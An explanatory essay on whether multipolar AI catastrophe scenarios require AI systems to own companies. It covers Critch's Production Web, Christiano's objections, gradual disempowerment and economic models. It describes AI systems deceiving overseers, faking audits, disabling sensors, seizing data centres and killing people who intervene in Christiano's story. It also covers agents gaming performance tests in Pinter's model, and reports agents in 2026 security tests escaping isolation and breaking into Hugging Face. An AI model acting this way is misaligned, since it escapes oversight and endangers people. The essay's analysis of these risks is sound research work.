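# Do multipolar AI catastrophe stories need AI systems to own and run companies?

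## Tool, manager or owner: three roles an AI system can have in a firm

Multipolar AI catastrophe stories describe a future in which many powerful AI systems, companies or states share the world, none of them dominates, and people still lose control of it. In many of these stories, people lose control through the economy. Companies hand their decisions to software, and the automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, until nobody outside them can redirect or stop them. The AI systems may need to own the money, factories and shares themselves, or it may be enough for them to manage companies that people still own on paper. A legislature that wanted to prevent such a catastrophe would need a different law in each case, since a ban on AI ownership would not affect a firm that a person owns and an AI system runs.

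Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, uses the AI forecasting term "multipolar" for scenarios with several AI-enabled superpowers and "unipolar" for scenarios with only one. In Critch's stories, including one about a "production web" of automated companies, humanity dies out although no single person, firm or machine is the cause. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

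How fast the catastrophe happens is a separate matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, without an abrupt takeover, while Critch tells both slow and fast stories.

A singleton has little use for property law because it can already take whatever it wants. In a multipolar world, each system has to get its electricity, chips and land from others who can refuse, and owning things is one of the main ways to deal with them. The question of ownership therefore comes up for multipolar stories in particular.

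### What a company is in law

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Natural persons are recognised because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities that the law gives certain rights and duties. Companies are the usual example, but temples in India and a river in New Zealand also qualify. Both kinds are "legal persons", meaning that they can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in their own name.

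Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies. The state's *General Corporation Law* gives every corporation the power to own and sell property, make contracts, borrow money, appoint officers and agents, and sue or be sued in its own name. A corporation also exists indefinitely unless its founding certificate sets an end date.

Larkfield Couriers is an invented delivery firm, a Delaware corporation with forty vans, a depot and a bank account. Ruth holds 60 per cent of the shares, her sister Ana holds the rest, and Ana is the only director. Their shares give them votes and a claim on any profit the company pays out, but the vans belong to Larkfield, so neither sister can take one as her own.

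Directors manage the company or oversee those who do. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and it lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director, usually without giving a reason. Officers, such as a chief executive, get their posts and duties from the bylaws or the board. So Ruth can remove Ana, and Ana can dismiss whoever runs the vans day to day.

Suppose a van hits a pedestrian and a court orders Larkfield to pay $3 million, but everything the company has would sell for only $1 million. The pedestrian can collect the $1 million. Ruth and Ana lose the value of their shares but keep their houses, because Delaware gives stockholders limited liability by default, meaning they don't have to pay the company's debts unless their own conduct makes them liable. Courts can set this rule aside and hold the owners liable when someone has used the company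 for fraud or injustice, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

### Title and control

Title is legally recognised ownership, and control is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset. A courier who owns her van has both. Companies separate the two by design, and did so long before software could be put in charge of one.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the standard reason for separating ownership from management. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price would miss the saving if the market price fell, and many other things, such as doubts about a supplier's quality, can upset a planned purchase. Owners therefore let managers use their judgement. Delaware law supports this arrangement. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the state, describes a policy of deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Stockholders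 must consent to some major transactions, but the board makes ordinary business decisions.

Legal ownership matters because the owner can dismiss people. Ruth may know nothing about delivery routes, but as the owner she can still replace the person who does. An owner can lose control gradually, without any document recording the change, whereas ownership itself passes at a definite moment, usually with a signature.

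### Three roles at one delivery firm

**Tool.** Each morning an AI system suggests a price for every route, and Larkfield's dispatcher, Omar, accepts or changes it. Only Ana and Omar can make payments from the bank account. Either can close the program, and Larkfield then goes back to last year's price list. If the firm overcharges a customer on the software's advice, the customer sues Larkfield, because the law treats an algorithm's error as its user's. Chesterman compares the algorithm to a pen, whose slips bind the writer.

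All this assumes that Omar really decides the prices. If he approves nine hundred of them in ten minutes, the system is setting them, even if setting prices is formally his job.

**Manager.** Now the system sets the prices itself, signs orders for fuel and new vans, and hires the drivers. Ruth and Ana still hold the same shares. Larkfield is now an AI-run firm, a company whose AI system makes the decisions but whose owners are people or ordinary companies.

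Software already does part of a manager's job. According to IMD's *beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, algorithms hire, evaluate, pay and fire gig workers on delivery platforms such as DoorDash, which has about 340 gig workers for every employee. The essay *machine organizations* describes the same change in taxis: a human dispatcher sent out the cab at an old taxi firm, software gives the driver orders at Uber, and machines have replaced both dispatcher and driver in Tesla's robotaxi service. These companies still have human executives, so the examples show software managing workers rather than a whole firm.

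At Larkfield the system can spend the company's money up to the limit Ana has set. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a formal version of this arrangement called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. The human owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager. Without the certificate, no contract, loan application or sale of assets counts as the company's act. The manager can give narrower permissions to other AI systems. Identifiable humans must own every A-corp, so in the terms used here its AI system is a manager, even though Arbel and colleagues describe A-corps as the way AI systems will hold the resources they need.

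Legally, Ana can switch the system off, and Ruth can replace Ana if she refuses, just as if the manager were human. In practice, switching it off gets harder as the system takes over more of the work. If nobody else knows the drivers' shifts or the terms agreed with suppliers, switching it off might leave forty vans idle in the depot for a week, so Ana would want a very good reason to do it.

The injured pedestrian still sues Larkfield. No AI system has legal personhood, and the current practice, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to trace an AI system's actions back to a legal person and through that person to humans. It cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline was held liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. Markovic reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) that since January 2026 a California statute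 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

**Owner.** Suppose Ruth and Ana are gone and no person has replaced them. Nobody has a claim to Larkfield's profits or holds the votes to dismiss the system. Larkfield is now an AI-owned firm, which means a company that has no human owner at the end of the ownership chain and whose assets serve whatever its AI system pursues. The system cannot legally hold shares, because it is not a legal person. "Owner" here means whoever or whatever receives the benefits and has final control, regardless of the legal arrangement.

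The daily business might hardly change. Fagan imagines a newsletter that software compiles, sends to subscribers and collects payment for, with no managers. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the software would go on publishing and taking payments. Larkfield's vans would still go out in the morning too. But the profit that used to go to two sisters as dividends would stay in the firm, and the system could spend all of it on anything the law and its suppliers allow, such as more vans or more computing power for itself.

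Nobody inside the firm can switch the AI system off, but outsiders still can, at least for a while. The data centre that hosts the system could cut it off, a creditor could seize the vans, and the Attorney General of the State of Delaware could go to court to have the company dissolved. Fagan proposes that when software in the cloud has no traceable owner, the first party to gain access to it and take custody of it should become the owner. Under that rule, an outsider could also take over an ownerless firm by breaking into its software.

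The pedestrian sues Larkfield and collects whatever assets it has, just as when the sisters owned it. But there is no longer a person behind the company who might also be held responsible. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose paper Markovic summarises, use the term "machine corporation" for a company that AI runs with no person in real control. The law can at most fine or dissolve such a company, since there is nobody to imprison.

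### An owner in name only

Hoel and Aguirre's phrase "real control" points to a case that the three roles leave out. Suppose Ruth and Ana have transferred their shares to Colin, who is now the sole shareholder and director. Larkfield pays him $500 a month, and he signs whatever the system sends him. Colin is a nominee, someone who is an owner or officer on paper but follows someone else's instructions.

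On the register, this is an AI-run firm with a human owner, but it operates very much like an AI-owned one. Colin signed for the bank account, but the system has the passwords and chooses the payments. The pedestrian sues Larkfield and can perhaps also sue Colin for things he did himself, though Colin is paid only $500 a month for the use of his name and may not have much money to recover.

Larkfield differs from a firm with no owner because Colin could dismiss the system tomorrow, and a court would back him. He could also empty the account and move abroad. The system keeps control of Larkfield only as long as Colin would rather have the $500 than the company, or doesn't realise he can choose. A nominee is therefore a weak point for an AI system that relies on one, and also for regulators. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, but they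 concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

A firm can also get here without anyone intending it. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective, describes a world in which nearly every country still requires human directors, but those directors increasingly let AI systems do much or all of their work. Ruth could drift into the same position without selling a share, if she cashed her dividends for ten years and never opened a report. Unlike Colin, she would still receive the profits, but she might no longer be able to run the company or find anybody who could.

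Writers give four answers to this question. Critch's stories support the view that AI managers are enough for a catastrophe, because competition between automated firms can take the economy out of human control while people still own the shares. A second view is that human owners keep control if their AI managers are aligned, meaning that the managers reliably pursue what the owners want. A third view, which follows from Hoel and Aguirre's warning, is that the dangerous step is allowing companies that AI runs and no person really owns or controls. By contrast, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in other work that Markovic mentions that people could be safer if AI systems had some legal rights.

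## The view that AI managers are enough

The main evidence for this view is the Production Web, a story Critch tells in several versions. In the first three, firms run by AI systems take the economy out of human control even though their boards still meet.

### The Production Web

In Version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that can plan and handle ordinary language, and competing software companies use it to build "management assistants". An assistant reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can also let it direct their staff and even settle quarrels. Firms in nearly every industry install the assistants, and in some firms they do the chief executive's job.

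Firms that automate less start to fall behind, because the most automated ones close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. These highly automated firms also come to trade with one another. This trade needs contracts, but AI systems can make them without being legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose human founder leaves market research, product design and fundraising to AI agents. In practice, those agents could buy data, license patents and even go to court.

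In Critch's story, the companies that trade with each other are in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they make everything they need, so this "production web" could keep running without outside companies. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant, which improves the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

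At this stage people are better off, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Each company seems to be maximising production in its industry, but its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that dates from the early days of the software. The companies then stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and pay one another in digital currencies, so regulators lose their paper trail.

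Critch describes the people legally in charge as "concerned and overwhelmed Board members" who can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts are little help because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have any reason to appease people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until humans can't survive.

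Critch doesn't mention shareholders, but a company with a board normally has them, and no step in this version transfers their shares to an AI system. Boards also appear in a later version by Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. They summarize the mechanism in four steps, without mentioning property in any of them. AI spreads while it helps its users, competition moves control from people to AI systems, people fail to agree on when to stop, and the automated companies close the loop of production and consumption, after which they have no commercial reason to protect anyone.

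A board that dismisses the software may lose the company's customers. Suppose Ana, Larkfield's director, dismisses it, as she legally can. Larkfield's customers are by now automated firms that expect a price within a second, and Larkfield can't give them one without the system, so they move to a rival courier. Ana has used all the power her position gives her, and the only result is that Larkfield goes out of business.

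So an owner has power only within the firm, while the danger in Critch's story comes from how firms deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, find the same limit in ordinary business use of AI agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change the whole system by itself. Once its agents deal with those of other organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

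### Changing the order, and changing the banks

Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it tends to reach the same outcome whichever agent carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Keeping one person away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

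Version 1b of the Production Web reaches the same ending but changes the order of automation. Coding assistants come first and replace engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. Later, a company in the web builds management software that decides what to make next and gives instructions to the coding assistants.

Version 1c differs in that some banks automate to keep up, so the companies don't need to switch to digital currencies. Regulators also do more, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or fall behind. Citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

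In all three versions, whenever a person or an institution slows production, a faster competitor takes over. Critch concludes that making individual AI systems safe, or shutting down individual companies, would not be enough. Governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure to produce more and faster, or change the terms on which firms deal with one another.

Critch wrote the endings of these thought experiments, so while they show that the story still makes sense with different details, they can't establish that real competition is strong enough to cause it. Version 1c, for instance, depends on countries undercutting one another, and would go differently if the large economies kept to common rules. Critch does consider the danger likely. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives a 50 per cent chance that people gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads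 to extinction. One reason, he writes in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), is that a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people would be okay with it.

Versions 1a to 1c never vary who owns the companies. If Critch is right about the process, ownership should be another detail that can change without changing the ending. In 1d, a faster version, blockchain-based organisations buy controlling shares in companies, and humanity still dies out.

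### Why the economy has served people

The Production Web doesn't fully explain why companies that grew by selling to people would stop making what people need. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that the economy has served people largely because it couldn't run without them. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers can afford it mainly because they do useful work themselves.

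People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and votes. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on human labour matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

If AI systems replace most workers, wages stop going to households and companies have less reason to make what households want. Several pressures push companies to replace workers. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that don't. A trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but face few equivalent rules for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes using AI even more attractive.

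Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments, which have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even dictators have depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, with automated police and armed forces, could ignore its citizens with even less risk.

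*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people may be richer than today. Their share of income from work falls towards zero, but they may live on returns from capital they own or on payments from the state, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. This version allows for human ownership. In the severe outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

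Neither outcome depends on AI systems owning property. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility in one sentence, along with the possibility that some AI systems may even effectively own themselves. They list restrictions on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy, as well as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will have strong reasons to hand authority to AI systems whatever the law says.

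However, the severe outcome is harder to reach if people own the firms. When software replaces Omar, Larkfield's dispatcher, his wages become profit, and Ruth and Ana have a claim on whatever profit the company pays out. Omar may go hungry, but the sisters can still buy food. They would lose out only if the profit stayed inside the company. An AI manager could legally cause this by recommending every year that Larkfield spend its profit on more vans and computers, and by persuading Ana to agree.

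Two other works test the idea that people are safe only while the economy needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI systems as bargaining partners. While the AI systems need something from people, competition among them increases the human share. Once that dependence ends, human cooperation is worth nothing to the AI systems, however many of them there are. But the AI systems in this model have resources of their own to share or keep, so the model doesn't show what happens when people own everything.

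*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because mass unemployment might cause a slump or a political backlash long before automated firms could do without human customers.

Keeping people involved in the work may not protect much either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems in practice, considers teams of humans and AI whose work no longer reflects the values that people working alone would have expressed. If such teams are more efficient, they could still outcompete people working alone.

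### Who owns the ascended economy?

The idea of an economy that runs without people is older than the Production Web. Critch credits Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", which means a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Its customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice.

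Alexander then replaces these people. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots make them and software runs the company. An algorithm also controls the venture capital fund that owns it. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive makes good business sense each time, but by the end the company no longer serves any human purpose.

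Although Alexander describes the result as "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists", the automated fund in his essay invests on behalf of people, and is supposed to return more money to them a few years later. He also argues that somebody had to invest in the first company, and if that company buys others, people still own them all indirectly. He therefore thinks that humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", although he isn't certain. In the terms used here, most of the companies in an ascended economy are AI-run firms whose human owners are many steps away.

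Alexander thinks that, with people at the end of every chain of companies, they could drop out of the economy only by accident. One company might make mining robots from steel while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever without a human customer. Or a hundred companies might stand between a mine and the nearest consumer, and if each slightly misjudged what the next one wanted, the mine might do something that no person would have asked for. The essay also describes a ride-hailing program that needs no owner and pays for its own computing power in Bitcoin, but the larger argument doesn't rely on it.

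People might not have much control even if they remain the ultimate shareholders of companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares future human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the political system, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully.

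Millidge argues that investors can in practice do little more than prevent the worst abuses by managers, because they usually hold small stakes in many companies and can't follow what goes on inside each one. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and they could coordinate more easily with one another. People might therefore pass the point of no return while they still owned most of the economy, even if AI systems owned nothing.

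Millidge also argues that growth will dilute the wealth of existing owners. If they lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have about half their original share after 69 rounds. In the Industrial Revolution the newcomers were other people, so humanity's total share did not shrink. For it to shrink, AI systems would have to build up capital of their own, which Millidge expects them to do. This part of the argument does need AI ownership, or at least an arrangement that works like it.

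*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is less pessimistic about the owners. It argues that labour-replacing AI will reduce society's incentive to care about people while making existing powers more effective and more entrenched. Ruth might then keep her wealth and influence while Omar lost both. That would be a disaster for most people, but some humans would still be in control, unlike at the end of Critch's stories.

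### Models with human owners

Economists have begun to model parts of this mechanism. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines whether sensible owners would keep automating even if they could see that it would hurt them. In its model, several identical firms each choose what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm's sales fall. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the damage. With ten equal firms, its rivals would bear about nine-tenths of the lost sales.

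So all the firms automate too much, even though they can see the fall in demand coming. A voluntary agreement to hold back doesn't work, because each firm does better by automating regardless of what the others do. The owners in this model make the decisions themselves, and no AI system disobeys anyone. This supports Critch's claim that competition can trap people who still have full legal control of their companies. The harm in the model falls short of extinction, and the possible remedies include government policy.

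*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, examines whether automated firms would drive out the others. Its model separates how well an AI system does its tasks from how well it coordinates. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before extra members make it less productive. In one simulation, only the AI's task skills improve, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually sheds all its human specialists. In another, coordination improves. Past a certain threshold, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed only by people, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once.

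Neither simulation includes ownership. Both assume people won't work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. When Imas and colleagues set the lowest wage people will accept at a quarter of that cost, human specialists keep their jobs even alongside an AI that is better at everything. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

Imas and colleagues also report that AI agents still coordinate poorly. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. But agents can already coordinate to some extent. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without needing property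 or legal status.

The model closest to Critch's story comes from Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, written at the Bank for International Settlements. People own every firm in it. Each owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A, and the agent diverts some amount, b, to an unauthorised task. It might, for instance, use the capacity to pass a performance test without producing the software that the owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent values and keeps formal authority over it, but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

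m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. X is the total capacity that all agents divert. As X rises, so does the probability q of a shared disaster that leaves only a fraction ρ of the economy's output. People can expect to keep a share m(X) = 1 − q + ρq of profit. If a disaster would leave 40 per cent of output, a 10 per cent chance of one makes m equal to 0.94, and a 50 per cent chance makes it 0.70.

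Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. A growing risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because agents can expect less from useful work while their test scores count as much as before. If this second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states, one with little diversion and one with a lot. In the high-diversion state, profits and consumption are both low, and no single owner can get the economy out of it.

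For now, Pinter's central estimates imply only one state, with fairly little diversion. These estimates are weak evidence because Pinter got them by asking leading AI models for plausible values. More pessimistic values imply much larger losses.

Owners in this model can also pay to check on their agents. If every firm does more checking, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which cancels some of the benefit. People can still gain if all firms together shift a little spending from new AI capacity to checking.

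Diversion would stop if the agents cared only about profit, since f(b) would be zero and they would gain nothing from the unauthorised task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar objection to Critch's story, arguing that owners with aligned managers wouldn't lose control in this way. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would still automate too much, because their owners themselves choose to.

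## The view that human owners keep control if their AI managers are loyal

Christiano made his objection in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021. He accepted much of the mechanism, writing that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with the other automated firms, and produce about as efficiently as possible. But he couldn't find a point in the story at which such a firm uses its resources against its own shareholders.

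Suppose Larkfield's AI manager pursues what Ruth and Ana want. It replaces the dispatcher, buys fuel from automated suppliers and puts nearly all the profit back into the business for ten years. From outside, Larkfield looks like any other company in the production web. But the manager bought all those vans for the sisters' benefit, so when Ruth wants to take money out, it pays her. Christiano argued that competition explains why firms invest so much, but not what people eventually do with the proceeds.

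Christiano also asked why the boards in Critch's story are so confused. An aligned chief executive, he argued, could explain to the directors where things were heading. Even if every other firm had gone wrong, that executive would want human help to avoid the disaster. And if drinking water ran short, aligned systems should work as hard to secure it as they do to get electricity for new factories. In Critch's story, the factories keep running while the people die. Christiano concluded that the systems could have done far better for their owners, knew it and didn't care. He called that misalignment, and thought the story was risky exactly to the extent that the systems were misaligned.

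Legal ownership matters much less on this view. Elsewhere in the debate, Christiano says that people who buy shares expect to receive dividends and to have a vote on replacing the chief executive if the company does badly. A loyal manager would pay the dividends and accept the result of the vote. A disloyal one might do neither while Ruth was still listed as a shareholder, so a law that barred AI systems from owning shares wouldn't protect her.

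### A catastrophe with satisfied shareholders

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a story he had written some months earlier, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). It begins much like the Production Web. Machine-learning systems run factories, design weapons and choose investments, until people can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another. So people judge the systems by results, and they see that shareholders get paid, products sell and account balances go up.

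Early on, some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. People respond by adding a large training penalty for any fraud discovered later, installing more cameras, and auditing the auditors. Each repair works for a while, but the systems learn to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem, which for years is almost the same as having no problems.

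In one multipolar catastrophe story, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives still decide what to delegate, but AI assistants give them their talking points. People train watchdog systems to look for danger, but these always find something frightening, so their warnings become useless. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with data that always shows good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

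This plot does not require AI systems to own property. The narrator talks about "my factory" and could still legally own it at the end. When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each one looked for actions that people would approve of in hindsight. None was trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interacted.

Competition still matters in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. At one stage people are frightened and understand enough to shut the factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The story might therefore end differently if the United States and China agreed to stop together. It is also not a forecast, because Christiano made alignment harder and the outcome worse than he expected, though he also made society more competent.

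### Boards that tell their managers to hurry

Critch accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that his stories describe a bargaining failure, in which everyone ends up in a system that everyone thinks is bad, and said he should have written this more plainly. But he didn't accept that an AI system is either aligned or misaligned. He treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to round a level close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

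This arithmetic applies to a firm where each decision builds on the last and nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose Larkfield's system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each has a 0.9999 chance of keeping the firm on a course the sisters would choose. The firm then has about a 37 per cent chance of still being on that course at the end of the year. The odds are much better if Ana keeps checking the decisions and can spot and reverse the wrong ones.

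Critch expects Ana to stop reviewing the system's plans. At first, the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board, and the directors' comments keep it closer to what they want. Then the board notices that the meetings slow the company down. At Larkfield, the system might bring its plans to Ana every Monday while a rival's system signs contracts all weekend. Ana tells it not to wait for her, and when it warns that its decisions will match her wishes less well, she tells it to go ahead anyway. Every other director in the industry does the same and wishes the others would stop. They fail to agree on a slower pace, and Critch names antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

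In this account the manager obeys its instructions throughout, but Christiano still called it misaligned. He saw a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what she really wants as a central example of the problem that alignment research tries to solve. If Ruth has to check every day to stop a manager from keeping her property, she has a bad manager, however fast it works. Christiano did agree that an aligned system wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining with others.

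Another participant suggested that the two men might be imagining different kinds of check. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and a board that skips the check is forgoing something that takes little effort. If the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

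Someone else asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't arrange the slowdown themselves. Each could warn its board and then propose terms to the other companies, many of which would also want a deal. Critch answered that bargaining tends to succeed on simple aims, such as producing more, and to fail on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for an example of how the American and Chinese widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries do, when an American firm that gave Chinese rivals its methods would lose business. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Although this is plausible, it doesn't explain why loyal managers could agree on prices but not on keeping their owners alive.

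Governments could also impose a slowdown. One commenter pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, their leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 per cent chance.

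Recent work on competition between AI developers gives some support to the hope of a bargain. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines whether rival firms could slow down together. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that a coordinated slowdown is possible but requires trust and transparency. However, only a few companies develop the most powerful AI, while a courier firm like Larkfield would have to reach an agreement with many more rivals.

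### Loyal to the shares or to the shareholder

Christiano's argument assumes that firms are meant to benefit their shareholders. In a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, the engineer Eric Drexler doubted that firms have this goal even now. He wrote that they generally try to raise the value of their shares, which can hurt the people who hold them. A company might become more valuable by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives. It might make customers, some of them shareholders, dependent on it and then exploit them. Or it might gain a little by destroying a competitor in which its own shareholders have invested, leaving them poorer overall.

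Suppose Larkfield's system is trained to raise the company's value, and it finds that the cheapest plan is to run old diesel vans past Ruth's house all night. Her shares go up, but her lungs get worse, so the system is harming the company's main owner while being perfectly loyal to the company.

Christiano could correctly answer that this system isn't aligned with Ruth. But loyalty is then a more demanding standard than it first appeared, because the manager has to care about Ruth's health and her other investments as well as her dividends. In a large listed company, it would have to do this for thousands of shareholders who want different things. A firm that asks a developer for a loyal manager may well get one that is loyal to the firm rather than to its shareholders.

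Kulveit and colleagues' argument is partly about this gap. They maintain that aligning each AI system with what its designers intend isn't enough, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. If Larkfield's AI manager lobbied for weaker labour laws, it would be doing what the company's owners had asked, and the same would be true of every other firm's AI manager.

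*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to their paper, doubts that this could take power from everyone. It argues that the people who own the capital and run the governments would still have money and formal authority, and that if alignment were solved they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were leading. These owners and officials would also be few enough to make a deal with one another. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The guess comes from what the author calls rough notes, written after a couple of days' work. Still, on this view, much of the danger disappears once the managers are loyal to actual people.

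### What dividends cost and what review costs

Critch also worried that firms whose only aim is to acquire resources would outcompete firms that spend some of theirs on people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent in a world where the average is 99 per cent would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when firms that ignore human values might quickly gain an advantage.

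Two invented examples show why the early period matters. In each, two firms start with the same amount of capital. If one multiplies its capital by a every year and the other by b, the first firm's share of their joint capital after t years is

aᵗ / (aᵗ + bᵗ)

In the first illustration, both firms earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other pays 1 per cent of its capital to people each year, so it grows by 9 per cent, and a is 1.09 while b is 1.10. After 50 years, the firm that pays people holds about 39 per cent of the joint capital. If it pays out only 0.1 per cent a year, it holds about 49 per cent. Even at the 1 per cent rate, a firm that started with $100 million would have about $7.4 billion after 50 years, and its next payment to people would be about $74 million.

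In the second illustration, one firm lets its AI manager act alone and doubles in size every year. The other makes its manager wait for human approval, which cuts its growth to 50 per cent a year. The firm that requires approval holds about 19 per cent of their joint capital after five years and about 5 per cent after ten. If approval had cut its growth only to 95 per cent, it would still hold about 47 per cent after five years.

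No economy today grows nearly this fast. The second example uses these rates because Critch is worried about a time when automated firms are growing very fast and people still need to check what they do. A firm could pay dividends through such a period at little cost, but a slow approval process might ruin it.

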